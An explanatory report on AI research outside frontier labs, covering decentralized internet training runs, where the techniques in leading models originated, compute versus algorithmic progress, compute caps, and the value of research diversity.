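The share of new AI PhDs in North America who took jobs in industry rose from about a fifth in 2004 to nearly 70% in 2020, according to *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research*, a 2023 study by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson. Since then, people have left the best-funded groups outside industry as well as universities.

Ai2's chief executive, Ali Farhadi, resigned in March 2026, when the institute had about 200 staff. Farhadi wanted to work on models at the largest scale, and the board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit". Farhadi joined Microsoft, and GeekWire later found that at least nine colleagues had gone with him, including the core of the OLMo team. Three of the ten kept their professorships at the University of Washington.

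Money was part of the reason. Ai2's main backer, a $3.1 billion foundation created on the instructions of Ai2's late founder, Paul Allen, is replacing its annual grant with funding for individual proposals. People familiar with the change told GeekWire that they expected it to favour practical applications over open language models. The foundation replied that Ai2's mission was unchanged and that its own plans were still being developed. In May Ai2's interim chief executive, Peter Clark, said that open models remained "fundamental" and listed scientific discovery, robotics and environmental work among the institute's other priorities (Ai2, 2026).

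Microsoft can use what these researchers learned about training good models cheaply, so their move is probably the most direct way OLMo has helped a company aiming for the frontier. They may have less freedom at Microsoft to try unusual ideas. In September Microsoft moved Langford's group into Microsoft AI, the division the former Ai2 researchers had joined, and Langford describes its leaders' philosophy as "scaling, and aggressively not research". He was writing about the end of a group he had helped to found, and the former Ai2 researchers may see the division differently.

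## Training over the internet: pooling scattered computers

Marin's largest run depended on a foundation that donated 768 chips in one cluster. Groups without such a donor can try to combine small sets of chips in different buildings or countries over ordinary internet connections. Google DeepMind developed the main method, and small companies and volunteers have since used it, or variations on it, to train models with up to 72 billion parameters.

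### Why training needs fast links

Developers usually give each machine a full copy of the model and a different part of each batch of text. Every machine computes its own gradient, then all of them average their gradients and make the same update. This keeps the copies identical, but the machines have to exchange a gradient as large as the model at every step.

A model with 10 billion parameters, at two bytes each, takes up 20 GB, or 160 gigabits. Sending that much data once at 100 megabits a second takes about 27 minutes. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes training a model of this size on machines with eight H100s each, where one step took about 23 seconds. If such a machine had to send 20 GB after every step over a 100-megabit connection, it would spend less than 2% of its time computing. The fastest links in data centres carry 3.2 terabits a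 second and would send 20 GB in a twentieth of a second.

### One exchange every 500 steps

Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, let each site train alone for a long time between exchanges. A round has four steps:

1. Every site starts from the same weights, θ.
2. Site i trains its copy on its own share of the text for, say, 500 steps with AdamW, and ends with weights θ(i).
3. The k sites exchange their changes and average them: Δ = (1/k) · Σ (θ − θ(i)).
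4. A second, "outer" optimizer treats Δ as a gradient and updates θ. All sites start the next round from the result.

Suppose a weight starts at 1.00 and two sites move it to 0.90 and 0.94. The average change is -0.08, so plain averaging would give 0.92. DiLoCo's outer optimizer adds momentum, which worked better than plain averaging.

In the example above, 500 steps take 3.2 hours and the exchange still takes 27 minutes, so the machines compute 88% of the time. Compressing each number from two bytes to one cuts the exchange time in half. SparseLoCo, a later method, sends only the 64 largest of every 4,096 numbers, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This shrinks the message from 20 GB to 0.27 GB, which takes 22 seconds to send. Each site keeps most of what it left out and adds it to the next message, so small changes build up until they are large enough to send.

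Douillard and colleagues found almost no loss of quality at small scale. With eight sites and a model of 150 million parameters, DiLoCo reached a perplexity of 15.02, compared with 15.30 for ordinary training with the same amount of computation and an exchange at every step. However, their largest model had only 400 million parameters, and adding sites makes training less efficient. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) draws on later tests of DiLoCo to estimate that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute. If every further eightfold increase wasted the same share, 10,000 sites would need six times the compute of a central cluster for the same result.

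### From 10 billion parameters to 72 billion

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Approximate compute (FLOP) | Who supplied the hardware | Open to strangers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 30 sponsors | No |
| Consilience, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 3 × 10^23 | Providers screened by Nous Research | No |
| Covenant-72B, 2025–26 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 5 × 10^23 | At least 70 participants | Yes |
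| Pluralis-8B, 2026 | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 3 × 10^22 | Owners of 330 machines, plus Pluralis | Yes |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 0.001 trillion | 7 × 10^20 | Macrocosmos, which rented it | No |

The start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 in 42 days on up to 14 machines at a time. The sponsors included Hugging Face and several people known only by pseudonyms. The sites synchronized every 100 steps, a cautious choice. With all sites in the United States, each synchronization took under two minutes, and the machines spent 96% of the time computing. With sites in Europe and Asia included, it took nearly eight minutes, and computing time fell to 83%. When four of 12 machines dropped out at once, the team went back to an earlier copy of the model. INTELLECT-1 scored 37.5% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. Nearly two years earlier, Meta's LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion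 parameters had scored 35.1% and 46.9% after training on the same amount of text.

Nous Research, the group behind YaRN, built a network called Psyche to train its Consilience model. Psyche compresses each update with Nous's own method, which converts the update into waves and sends only the strongest. Nous's *Democratizing AI* compares this to JPEG. Bowen Peng and Jeffrey Quesnelle, who both co-wrote *YaRN*, developed an earlier version with Diederik Kingma, co-inventor of Adam, the optimizer on which AdamW is based. Nous planned to train on 20 trillion tokens but stopped after 1.2 trillion, when the model still did no better than chance on MMLU. Nous's *The Next Phase of Psyche* presents the run as proof that the network works, and announces a move to smaller experiments and to fine-tuning a ByteDance model.

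Covenant-72B is the strongest result so far from a pooled run of this kind. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (*Covenant-72B*, 2026), from the company Covenant AI and the Montreal research institute Mila, trained it with SparseLoCo. About 17 participants contributed to each round, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 chips. The model scored 67.1% on MMLU, slightly above the 65.6% of Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. Some of its success comes from better data, because it learned mostly from DCLM's filtered web pages, which came out in 2024, a year after Llama 2. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes it as a model that people would have been pleased with in 2023 or 2024.

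Lidin and colleagues report that each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were busy 94.5% of the time. They give this figure for 20 participants who can each download at no more than 500 megabits a second. But their compression figures imply that each participant sends about 2 GB, and downloading that from 19 others at that speed would take about ten minutes. The actual connections were probably much faster, and a participant with an ordinary office connection would have waited longer.

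### Models too large for one machine

In all three runs, every site had to hold the whole model. Training typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, for the weights, the gradient and AdamW's running averages, so 72 billion parameters need about 1.15 terabytes. Cruz estimates in *Orion-100B* that a machine with eight B200s costs about $50 an hour, which in practice excludes almost everyone. Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, is developing a rival system.

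That system and a similar one from the start-up Pluralis give each machine only a few of the model's layers. A machine runs its layers on a piece of text and passes the results to the machine with the next layers. A machine with only one graphics card can therefore take part, but data has to cross the internet for every piece of text, not only when the machines exchange weights.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) compressed this traffic about 100-fold and trained Pluralis-8B in 40 days. Anyone with a 200-megabit connection and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory could apply to take part. More than half the contributed machines used Nvidia's RTX 4090 or 5090, which are gaming cards. But the typical machine had about 500 GB of ordinary memory, far more than a home computer, so many were probably servers or professional workstations.

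The run accepted about 60 outside machines at a time, and Pluralis provided another 44. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times, but training speed held steady except for two brief drops. For each unit of computing power, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a centralized H100 cluster. Judging by internet addresses, 612 applicants tried to join, more than the run could accept, and 208 got in.

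Orion-100B has more parameters than Covenant-72B but was only a short test. Macrocosmos rented 48 A100s in five American data centres and stopped after two days because of the cost. The network ran at about 65% of the speed of a central cluster while training, but it spent 18% of its time exchanging data, which reduced its overall speed to about 53% of the cluster's. It processed 9,000 tokens a second. At that rate, training on the usual 20 tokens per parameter would take more than seven years.

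### Cheats, idle chips and payment

If strangers can join a run, a participant could send random numbers and still collect the reward. Covenant's software, Gauntlet, tests a sample of updates by measuring the model's loss on a little text before and after applying each one. It assigns each participant particular text to train on. If an update lowers the loss more on random text than on the assigned text, the participant may have copied someone else's work, and Gauntlet gives it a negative score. Gauntlet also limits the size of each update so that no single participant can dominate the average.

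These tests catch useless work more easily than subtle sabotage. Nous considered having two machines do the same work and comparing the results, but even honest participants' machines round numbers differently, so their results never match exactly. A tolerance loose enough to accept those differences would also let small, consistent manipulation through. Nous called practical verification "still an open problem".

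Participants also need a reason to stay. A pooled network is cheapest when it uses chips that would otherwise be idle, but the chips' owners may leave as soon as someone offers them more money. Covenant rewards participants through Bittensor, a blockchain that distributes its own cryptocurrency. Cryptocurrency investors have also funded the companies directly. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that one such investor, Paradigm, led a $50 million funding round for Nous. Cryptocurrency money brings in hardware that no university could afford, but it makes the research depend on a volatile industry.

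Covenant's team left Bittensor in April 2026, within weeks of announcing its model. According to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), the remaining community then announced a trillion-parameter model. By August it had produced one with 8.6 billion parameters, described in dendriteholdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*. Participants competed instead of exchanging updates. Each took the current best model, trained it however they liked and submitted the result, which replaced the old model if its loss was clearly lower. Of 2,163 such challenges, 203 succeeded.

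A contest like this needs no fast links and rewards people for trying different methods. The developers report 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B. But they do not name the training datasets or show that they checked them for test questions, so the score is weak evidence. They also do not describe what the winners did differently, which other researchers would need to know to reuse the winning methods.

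### Reinforcement learning is easier to scatter

In reinforcement learning, much of the work is generating answers for a program to score. A machine that only generates answers doesn't exchange gradients. It downloads the current weights and sends back text, and a 10,000-token answer takes up only tens of kilobytes. It also needs less memory, because it doesn't store gradients or the optimizer's running averages. The answers can come from a copy of the model that is a few updates old, so the machine can keep working while new weights arrive.

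Prime Intellect used this approach for *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Strangers could join, and more than 800 machines took part. Epoch AI reports that the machines generating answers used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. One reason is that the software discarded groups of answers that were all correct or all incorrect. Participants still need fast connections, since downloading the model at two bytes per parameter takes 85 minutes at 100 megabits a second.

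INTELLECT-2 started from QwQ-32B, a model that Alibaba had already pretrained and taught to reason, so the network did only the last and cheapest part of the training. Although Prime Intellect promotes pooling, it went back to a central cluster for the larger INTELLECT-3, evidently because it found the cluster more practical for that run.

### How far behind the frontier

In December 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the largest pooled pretraining runs had used about a thousandth of the compute of the largest frontier runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, and that in frontier runs about fivefold. If both trends continued, pooled runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

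Epoch AI thinks finding enough chips is a bigger obstacle than slow connections, and does not expect pooled runs to catch up with the frontier this decade. Folding@home, a volunteer network that simulates proteins, reached 2.4 × 10^18 operations a second at its peak. In 100 days that would provide about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, roughly what GPT-4 took. The machines that maintain Bitcoin are worth about $30 billion, and the same money spent on AI chips could support a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Payment can attract hardware on this scale, but Bitcoin's machines earn money directly, whereas an open-weight model has no obvious way to repay the people who trained it.

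Growth seems to have slowed since that estimate. Covenant-72B used only about 1.6 times as much compute as Consilience, and neither Pluralis-8B nor Orion-100B came close to it. A 10^26 FLOP run would need about 200 times as much compute as Covenant-72B. Open Athena planned a 535-billion-parameter run on one donated cluster that would use about five times as much compute as Covenant-72B. A single generous donor is currently more useful than a global network to an outside group that wants a strong model soon.

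Pooling therefore only partly eases the compute limit. It can let outsiders train larger models than they otherwise could, though these are several years behind the frontier in quality. It helps less with research that needs many quick, controlled experiments, which are easier to run on a small cluster managed by one group. It also doesn't provide access to private data or relieve the shortage of specialists.

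The method may matter more to the frontier than these models do. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how a company could split one very large training run among a dozen of its own sites if no single location had enough electricity. Epoch AI expects companies to build larger single sites first, however. Companies would connect their sites with dedicated fibre, so they would have less use for the extreme compression that outsiders developed.

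DiLoCo was published by a frontier lab, DeepMind, and outsiders ran the large public tests, the reverse of what happened with Muon. Those tests used models up to 180 times the size of DeepMind's original ones, though Google may have run bigger tests in private. The idea of pooling computers is older than DiLoCo. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 training run that volunteers completed in 22 days on consumer hardware, which would have taken a standard eight-GPU machine more than three months.

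## Counting where the techniques in leading models came from

People mostly write about inventions that succeeded, so individual cases are a poor guide to where a typical technique comes from. A fairer test starts with a finished model and traces its techniques back to their sources. Barnett did this for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 3, two leading open-weight models of 2024 whose developers described their training in unusual detail.

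### Thirty-six techniques

Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that favours international limits on AI. Barnett wanted to know how much compute researchers need to find better training methods. The catalogue contains 36 pretraining techniques that one or both companies used. For each technique, Barnett added up the FLOP used for every model in the original paper, and recorded the speed of the hardware and whether the inventors worked in industry or academia.

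By Barnett's labels, 29 techniques came from industry and seven from academia. The seven are:

- FlashAttention
- the optimizer AdamW
- byte-pair encoding, which builds tokens by merging characters that often occur together
- RMSNorm, which keeps the numbers inside a network at a steady size
- annealing on high-quality data
- context parallelism, which splits a long text among many chips
- warp specialization, which gives different jobs to different groups of threads on a GPU, and which Stanford researchers published in 2014 for simulating combustion

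The industry label covers both Google and small firms such as Zhuiyi Technology, which developed RoPE. LLM.int8(), a method for running models with 8-bit numbers, also counts as industry, although its first author, Tim Dettmers, was a doctoral student at the University of Washington who worked with people at Meta and Hugging Face. Counting both techniques as the work of outside groups brings those groups' total to nine of 36, or a quarter.

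| Kind of technique | Total | Labelled academic | From outside groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Data and tokens | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Cheaper or faster steps | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| Scaling laws | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Training across many chips | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Training method | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| All | 36 | 7 | 9 |

Other entries are debatable. Barnett credits the raising of RoPE's base to a Meta paper from September 2023, but bloc97 had posted the same idea on Reddit that summer. Sea AI Lab in Singapore and the British chip designer Graphcore supplied one technique each. Neither trained leading models, though it is hard to call either a small firm. Adding these three techniques would raise the total from nine to 12. On the other hand, Meta may have developed annealing without help from the university-led DCLM project, and LLM.int8() could be credited to Meta. Dropping those two instead would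 leave seven.

Developers also tend to cite their own work. Barnett points out that DeepSeek invented five of the 17 techniques in DeepSeek-V3. Meta invented four of the techniques in Llama 3. Outside groups supplied a third of the 27 techniques that the two companies took from elsewhere.

### What the techniques cost to find

About half of the 36 techniques would have been possible even if nobody could use more compute than OpenAI used to train its 2019 model, GPT-2. About half would also have been possible if nobody could use more than eight H100s. Leaving out nine techniques that took almost no computation, the median for companies was about 7 × 10^22 FLOP, more than 100 times the median of about 4 × 10^20 for outside groups. Companies found all of the eleven techniques that took over 5 × 10^22 FLOP except annealing.

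Totals like these don't show how much hardware an experiment needs at once. Testing PTD-P, a method from Nvidia-led research for splitting a model among chips, took a negligible amount of computation but needed hardware as fast as 1,536 A100s. That helps explain why companies found eight of the nine techniques for training across many chips.

Discovery is also getting more expensive. Among techniques that took significant computation to discover, the amount used grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, while the computation a dollar could buy grew by a factor of only 1.3, so the typical cost nearly doubled each year. If the trend continues, the median technique of 2028 will take 10^24 FLOP to discover, two-fifths of what Marin's largest run used. Some of this growth may not be necessary, since researchers run bigger experiments when they have more chips. Barnett suggests that a chip shortage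 would push them to use less computation.

Developing these techniques took more compute than these figures show, because papers rarely report failed attempts. Barnett also counted only the paper that introduced each technique, and showing that a technique works at scale can take far more compute. Companies usually pay for that step, as Moonshot did with Muon. The catalogue also leaves out post-training and anything closed labs invented but did not publish.

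### The parts of gpt-oss

OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss is a rare view into one of those labs. It names the main parts of the model and cites a source for most of them. Sorted by where the inventors worked, there are 15:

| Origin | Parts of gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| Google | Transformer; mixture of experts; SwiGLU, a function inside each expert; grouped-query attention, which shares keys and values among heads |
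| OpenAI | Layers that alternate between full attention and a 128-token window; the placement of normalization, which it took from GPT-2 |
| Other companies | PyTorch (Meta); the 4-bit number format MXFP4 (a hardware consortium) |
| Outside groups | RMSNorm and byte-pair encoding (University of Edinburgh); RoPE (Zhuiyi); YaRN (Nous Research and others); the adjustable softmax (Evan Miller and an MIT-led team); Triton, a language for GPU programs (Harvard); FlashAttention (Stanford) |

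Outside groups account for seven of the 15, a much larger share than in Barnett's catalogue. Two of the seven attributions are uncertain, because OpenAI may have developed its softmax independently and does not cite a source for byte-pair encoding, which the Edinburgh researchers had adapted from a data compression method. Triton's creator, Philippe Tillet, later joined OpenAI and is listed among the card's contributors.

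Outside groups' high share partly reflects what OpenAI chose to describe. Anyone who downloads the model can see 12 of the 15 parts in its files, so OpenAI revealed little by naming them. The card does not name the optimizer, describe how OpenAI split the training among chips, or list the sources of the "trillions of tokens" of training data. It describes the post-training as using reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind OpenAI's o3 model. Companies supplied most of the techniques for large-scale training in Barnett's catalogue, so outside groups' share would probably be smaller in a complete list for gpt-oss.

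### Why closed labs leave so few traces

A lab can test a method from a public paper and use it without telling anyone. Acknowledging the source would show competitors which of thousands of published ideas are worth their time. Outsiders therefore seldom know which published ideas a closed lab has adopted.

The labs have recently published more about their progress, but not about where their techniques came from. On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, released the company's pretraining losses back to GPT-3.5, and Kaplan replied with Anthropic's on 4 December. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, explains that labs had guarded these curves because they reflect the combined quality of a company's data, architecture and algorithms. For the same reason, a curve doesn't show which technique lowered the loss or who invented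 it.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three other things to publish: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. None of these would show where methods come from. When METR studied Anthropic from the inside, some of the company's redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

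### Two Google inventions

Counting techniques gives each one equal weight, although some matter far more than others. One study estimated that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, most of them at MIT, later tried to measure how much each technique contributed to that gain in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025).

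They first trained small models with one component changed at a time, and measured how much compute each version needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together predicted a total reduction by a factor of 21.7, but combining all the changes in one model gave only 7.9.

They then tested whether the gains grow with scale. For each architecture, they fitted a curve of the form

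loss = floor + A · C^(−a)

where C is compute. If one architecture has a larger exponent a, its advantage increases with every rise in compute. They found such a difference between the Transformer and the LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time. To reach an easy target, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer, and to reach a harder one, 29 times. Extending the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, gave a gain of 352.

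The other large gain came from dividing compute better between model size and training text. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan advised developers to spend most extra compute on larger models. DeepMind's Chinchilla study of 2022 found that the amount of training text should grow as fast as model size. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that the better split had produced a 3.7-fold gain by 2023. Later researchers traced the 2020 error partly to the small size of the models tested, so even a frontier lab can draw the wrong conclusion from small experiments.

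All the other improvements included in the estimate contributed a factor of 2.6, and the three factors multiply to about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which lets the shares add up, the Transformer accounts for 72% of the total and Chinchilla for 16%. These two inventions from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind therefore make up 88%, which leaves at most 12% for outside groups.

This estimate is fragile because it depends on a long extrapolation. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training it takes about 10^17 FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than the 2023 level. When the team varied the gap between the exponents by 25% either way, the two inventions still accounted for most of the gain. But the team did not test data selection, and its total differs from the earlier 22,000 by an unexplained factor of 6.5.

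The choice of starting point matters just as much. Measured from 2017, when the Transformer already existed, the remaining gain is about 9.6, and Chinchilla accounts for 58% of it. The other 42% includes RoPE and RMSNorm, which came from outside groups, and mixture of experts, which also came from Google. The Transformer itself built on university research by Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio, who introduced attention for machine translation in 2014.

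Google invented the Transformer without using an unusual amount of compute. Barnett estimates that the experiments took 4 × 10^19 FLOP, and the team trained every model on one machine with eight GPUs, which a university could also have done. The Chinchilla study took about 2,600 times as much compute, and few universities could have paid for it. If future breakthroughs also show their full value only at scale, groups outside the leading labs could find one and not recognise its importance.

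### How much was just compute?

Perhaps techniques of any origin matter little at the frontier. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro and fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 · log₁₀(compute) + period + company + remainder

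Here y is the score, corrected for guessing. The left side, called the log-odds, is 0 for a score of 50% and 2.2 for 90%. The period term measures progress that all developers shared, and the company term measures a developer's lasting advantage. At equal compute, the log-odds were 0.69 higher for models from the last period than for models from the first. Multiplying compute by ten adds 0.79, so shared progress raised scores by the same amount as multiplying compute by 10^(0.69/0.79), or 7.5.

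They then compared the best model in their first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in their last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5.

| Source of the improvement | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More compute | +2.9 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Company advantage | +0.3 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 |
| Total (figures rounded) | +2.5 |

Compute alone more than accounts for the rise. They calculate that compute explained 77% of the first model's performance and 88% of the second's, and they put its share at the frontier at 80–90%.

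The comparison probably exaggerates the role of compute. It starts from Llama 2, although GPT-4 had come out four months earlier and was much stronger. Mertens and colleagues put the growth in compute at nearly 5,000-fold, but measured from GPT-4, which used roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the growth would be about 200-fold. Their figure for GPT-4.5, 4 × 10^27 FLOP, is an outside estimate, though the pattern held when they left out models with such estimates. They also excluded reasoning models, which accounted for much of the progress at the frontier by early 2025, and including ten of them made compute less dominant.

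Their own results for large models also look different. Among 61 large models from major developers, ten times more compute added only 0.47, and the last period's advantage was 0.80. By these figures, shared progress was worth about as much as a 50-fold increase in compute, and the 5,000-fold increase would explain about 70% of the rise from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. These numbers are rough because the sample is small, but they allow for a much larger contribution from technique.

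Technique mattered more for cheaper models. Among major developers, the compute needed to score 15% fell 50-fold, and shared progress and company advantages contributed about equally. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) prove in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that on any test with a maximum score, cheap models eventually catch up with expensive ones if both keep benefiting from better methods and hardware. On an open-ended measure, such as the length of task a model can complete, the richer developer can stay ahead. Published techniques could therefore make ordinary abilities cheap everywhere while richer developers still lead on the longest tasks.

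### Techniques that look like compute

A deeper problem with comparing technique and compute is that some techniques increase the compute a lab can use. Mertens and colleagues estimate compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. If a technique lets the same chips do more useful arithmetic, a lab can train a bigger model for the same money, and the equation counts the whole improvement as compute. Suppose FlashAttention makes a training run 1.7 times faster, as it did for GPT-2 medium, and the lab uses the time saved to train on more text. The predicted score rises by 0.79 · log₁₀(1.7), or 0.18, and none of that increase counts as shared progress.

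*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the same effect for hardware. Engineers must work hard to keep chips busy as the chips get faster and training spreads over more of them. If they succeed, the share of each chip's computing capacity in use stays level from year to year, so an outside observer sees more compute and no progress in technique. Gundlach and colleagues also acknowledge that their measure misses FlashAttention and methods for splitting a model across chips.

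In Barnett's catalogue, 13 of the 36 techniques change how fast a calculation runs or how much memory it uses, but not its result. A regression that attributes their gains to compute therefore doesn't show that ideas hardly matter at the frontier. But only three of the 13 came from universities (FlashAttention, context parallelism and warp specialization), and a fourth came from Sea AI Lab. Most of the credit given to compute would instead go to engineers at companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft and Google.

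### Anthropic's account, and how much is public

Anthropic's account, from December 2026, supports the opposite conclusion from Mertens and colleagues. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress has been the main source of growth in model capabilities in recent years. Sam McCandlish, the company's chief architect, posted around the same time that people often overestimate the compute behind its models, as 机器之心 reports. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used less than a fortieth of the compute that Mertens and colleagues assume for GPT-4.5, a much weaker model from early 2025. Even if that assumption is ten times too high, more compute cannot explain the improvement.

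Anthropic knows the true figures but has not said which techniques were responsible. Its account also covers later models and, unlike the regression, includes reasoning models. Anthropic's account and the regression could each be right about the period they cover.

How a lab measures progress also affects the result. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, guesses that labs compare the compute used to train each new model with the compute last year's methods would have needed to match it. In a hypothetical example, a lab uses 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model that would have taken 10^26 with the old methods, a gain of about three. At last year's budget of 10^25, the gain from the new methods might have been only 2.5, so part of the apparent progress came from extra compute. Davidson thinks this effect is small over a single year, but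 it was very large over the decade that Gundlach and colleagues studied.

Outside estimates of the speed of progress vary widely. The study behind the 22,000-fold figure found that the compute needed for a given ability fell about threefold a year, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates about sixfold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates 16- to 60-fold a year for 2023–2025, including post-training. A LessWrong commenter objected that MIRI's result depends on a few models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods.

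Nobody outside the labs can say how much of this progress came from published work. The best clue is the decomposition by Mertens and colleagues, in which shared progress made up about 70% of the identified gain from technique at the frontier and about half for small models. If a quarter of shared techniques came from outside groups, as in Barnett's catalogue, they would account for somewhere between 12% and 18% of the gain from technique. This estimate is very crude because it assumes that all techniques matter equally, which Gundlach and colleagues found to be false, and because "shared" progress includes discoveries that several companies made separately and never published. It also doesn't cover 2026, when labs may be keeping more of their methods secret.

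### Would limits on compute stop the discoveries?

Some proposals for controlling AI would cap the compute any developer may use. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, because researchers could have developed half the catalogued techniques under very strict caps and could have found ways to develop the rest with less compute. By the same reasoning, American export controls on chips are unlikely to slow the discovery of better algorithms in rival countries. Caps could matter more by 2028 if the compute needed to discover new techniques keeps rising.

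Weighting techniques by importance makes compute caps look more effective. With compute capped at GPT-2's level, Google could still have invented the Transformer, but DeepMind could not have run the Chinchilla experiments, and nobody could have trained a model large enough to get most of the Transformer's benefit. Gundlach and colleagues therefore expect limits on compute to slow algorithmic progress substantially.

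Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, also argues for limits on research compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. With the same researchers, halving compute would slow progress by 27%, and cutting it by 90% would slow progress by 65%. The formula assumes that every kind of research depends equally on compute. Barnett's catalogue suggests that some kinds depend on it less than others, and outside groups mostly do research that needs little compute.

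Published techniques also weaken a cap over time. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* about plans that would let researchers publish better algorithms freely and rely on inspectors to monitor every computing cluster large enough to use them dangerously. Such plans work only while dangerous models need large clusters. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's figure covers most of its models, so the strongest may have used more. But if the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, what takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 4 × 10^23 in five years, less than volunteers have already pooled over the internet for Covenant-72B.

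## How varied outside research is and what variety adds

Outside groups supplied about a quarter of the techniques in Barnett's catalogue, but that share does not show why they succeeded. It may be because there are so many of these groups, or because they tried things that companies were not trying. Only the second would be a benefit of research diversity, which means the range of different approaches across a field, not the number of people or papers.

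### Fifty attempts or five

Suppose fifty teams each have a 2% chance of finding a better training method. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. If the teams instead form five groups of ten, and every team in a group tries the same idea, there are only five independent attempts, and the chance falls to 1 − 0.98^5, or 9.6%. The expected number of successful teams is one in both cases, but in the second case each success is ten teams finding the same method.

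Copying can still make sense if the popular ideas are much better. For the five shared ideas to match fifty independent attempts, each would need an 18% chance of success instead of 2%.

Ideas also differ in how much they help, so how widely they vary matters as well as how many there are. Suppose the compute savings from ideas follow a bell curve centered on zero.

| Distinct ideas | Standard deviation of the savings | Expected saving from the best idea |
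|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 points | 11.6% |
| 50 | 5 points | 11.2% |
| 50 | 10 points | 22.5% |

Doubling the spread in the value of ideas doubles the expected value of the best one, even though the average idea is still worthless. Seger and colleagues valued high-variance strategies in this sense.

These calculations assume that failed projects use few resources and that somebody can recognise the best idea. If the random error in a small test is as large as the spread among the ideas, the idea that looks best will save about 16% on average, not 22.5%. A company that ran fifty independent projects would get the same benefit, so the case for outside research depends on outsiders trying things a company would not.

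### Why scientists crowd together

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, asked in *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990) how a community should divide its researchers between a promising method and a less promising one. Suppose ten teams working on method A have a 60% chance of success. Moving two of them to method B lowers A's chance to 58% and gives B a 15% chance, so the chance that at least one method works rises to 64%. But if each team picks the method more likely to succeed, all ten will choose A.

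Kitcher answered that ambition can help. If the teams on a successful method share the credit equally, each of the ten teams on A can expect 6% of it. A team that works on B alone does better, because it has an 8% chance of getting all the credit. Some teams will therefore switch out of self-interest, which benefits the community. Ryan Muldoon and Michael Weisberg objected in 2011 that this requires scientists to know what everyone else is doing and how likely each method is to work. AI researchers can see from new papers which methods are popular, but they have little idea how likely each one is to work.

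Kevin Zollman, in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010), simulated scientists who learn from one another's experiments which of two methods works better. Each scientist uses whichever method currently looks better and shares the results. If everyone sees every result, an early run of bad luck can turn the whole community against the better method, and nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities that share less take longer to agree but are right more often. Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. After a large 1954 study found no bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria caused ulcers, until Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it in the 1980s.

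Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor showed in 2017 that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard, either because the two methods are nearly equal or because each scientist has little data. Research on training methods is often hard in this sense, since most gains are small and a university can afford few large runs. For example, an early loss to a standard optimizer may have put people off Muon's forerunner.

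### Can a mixed group beat the best?

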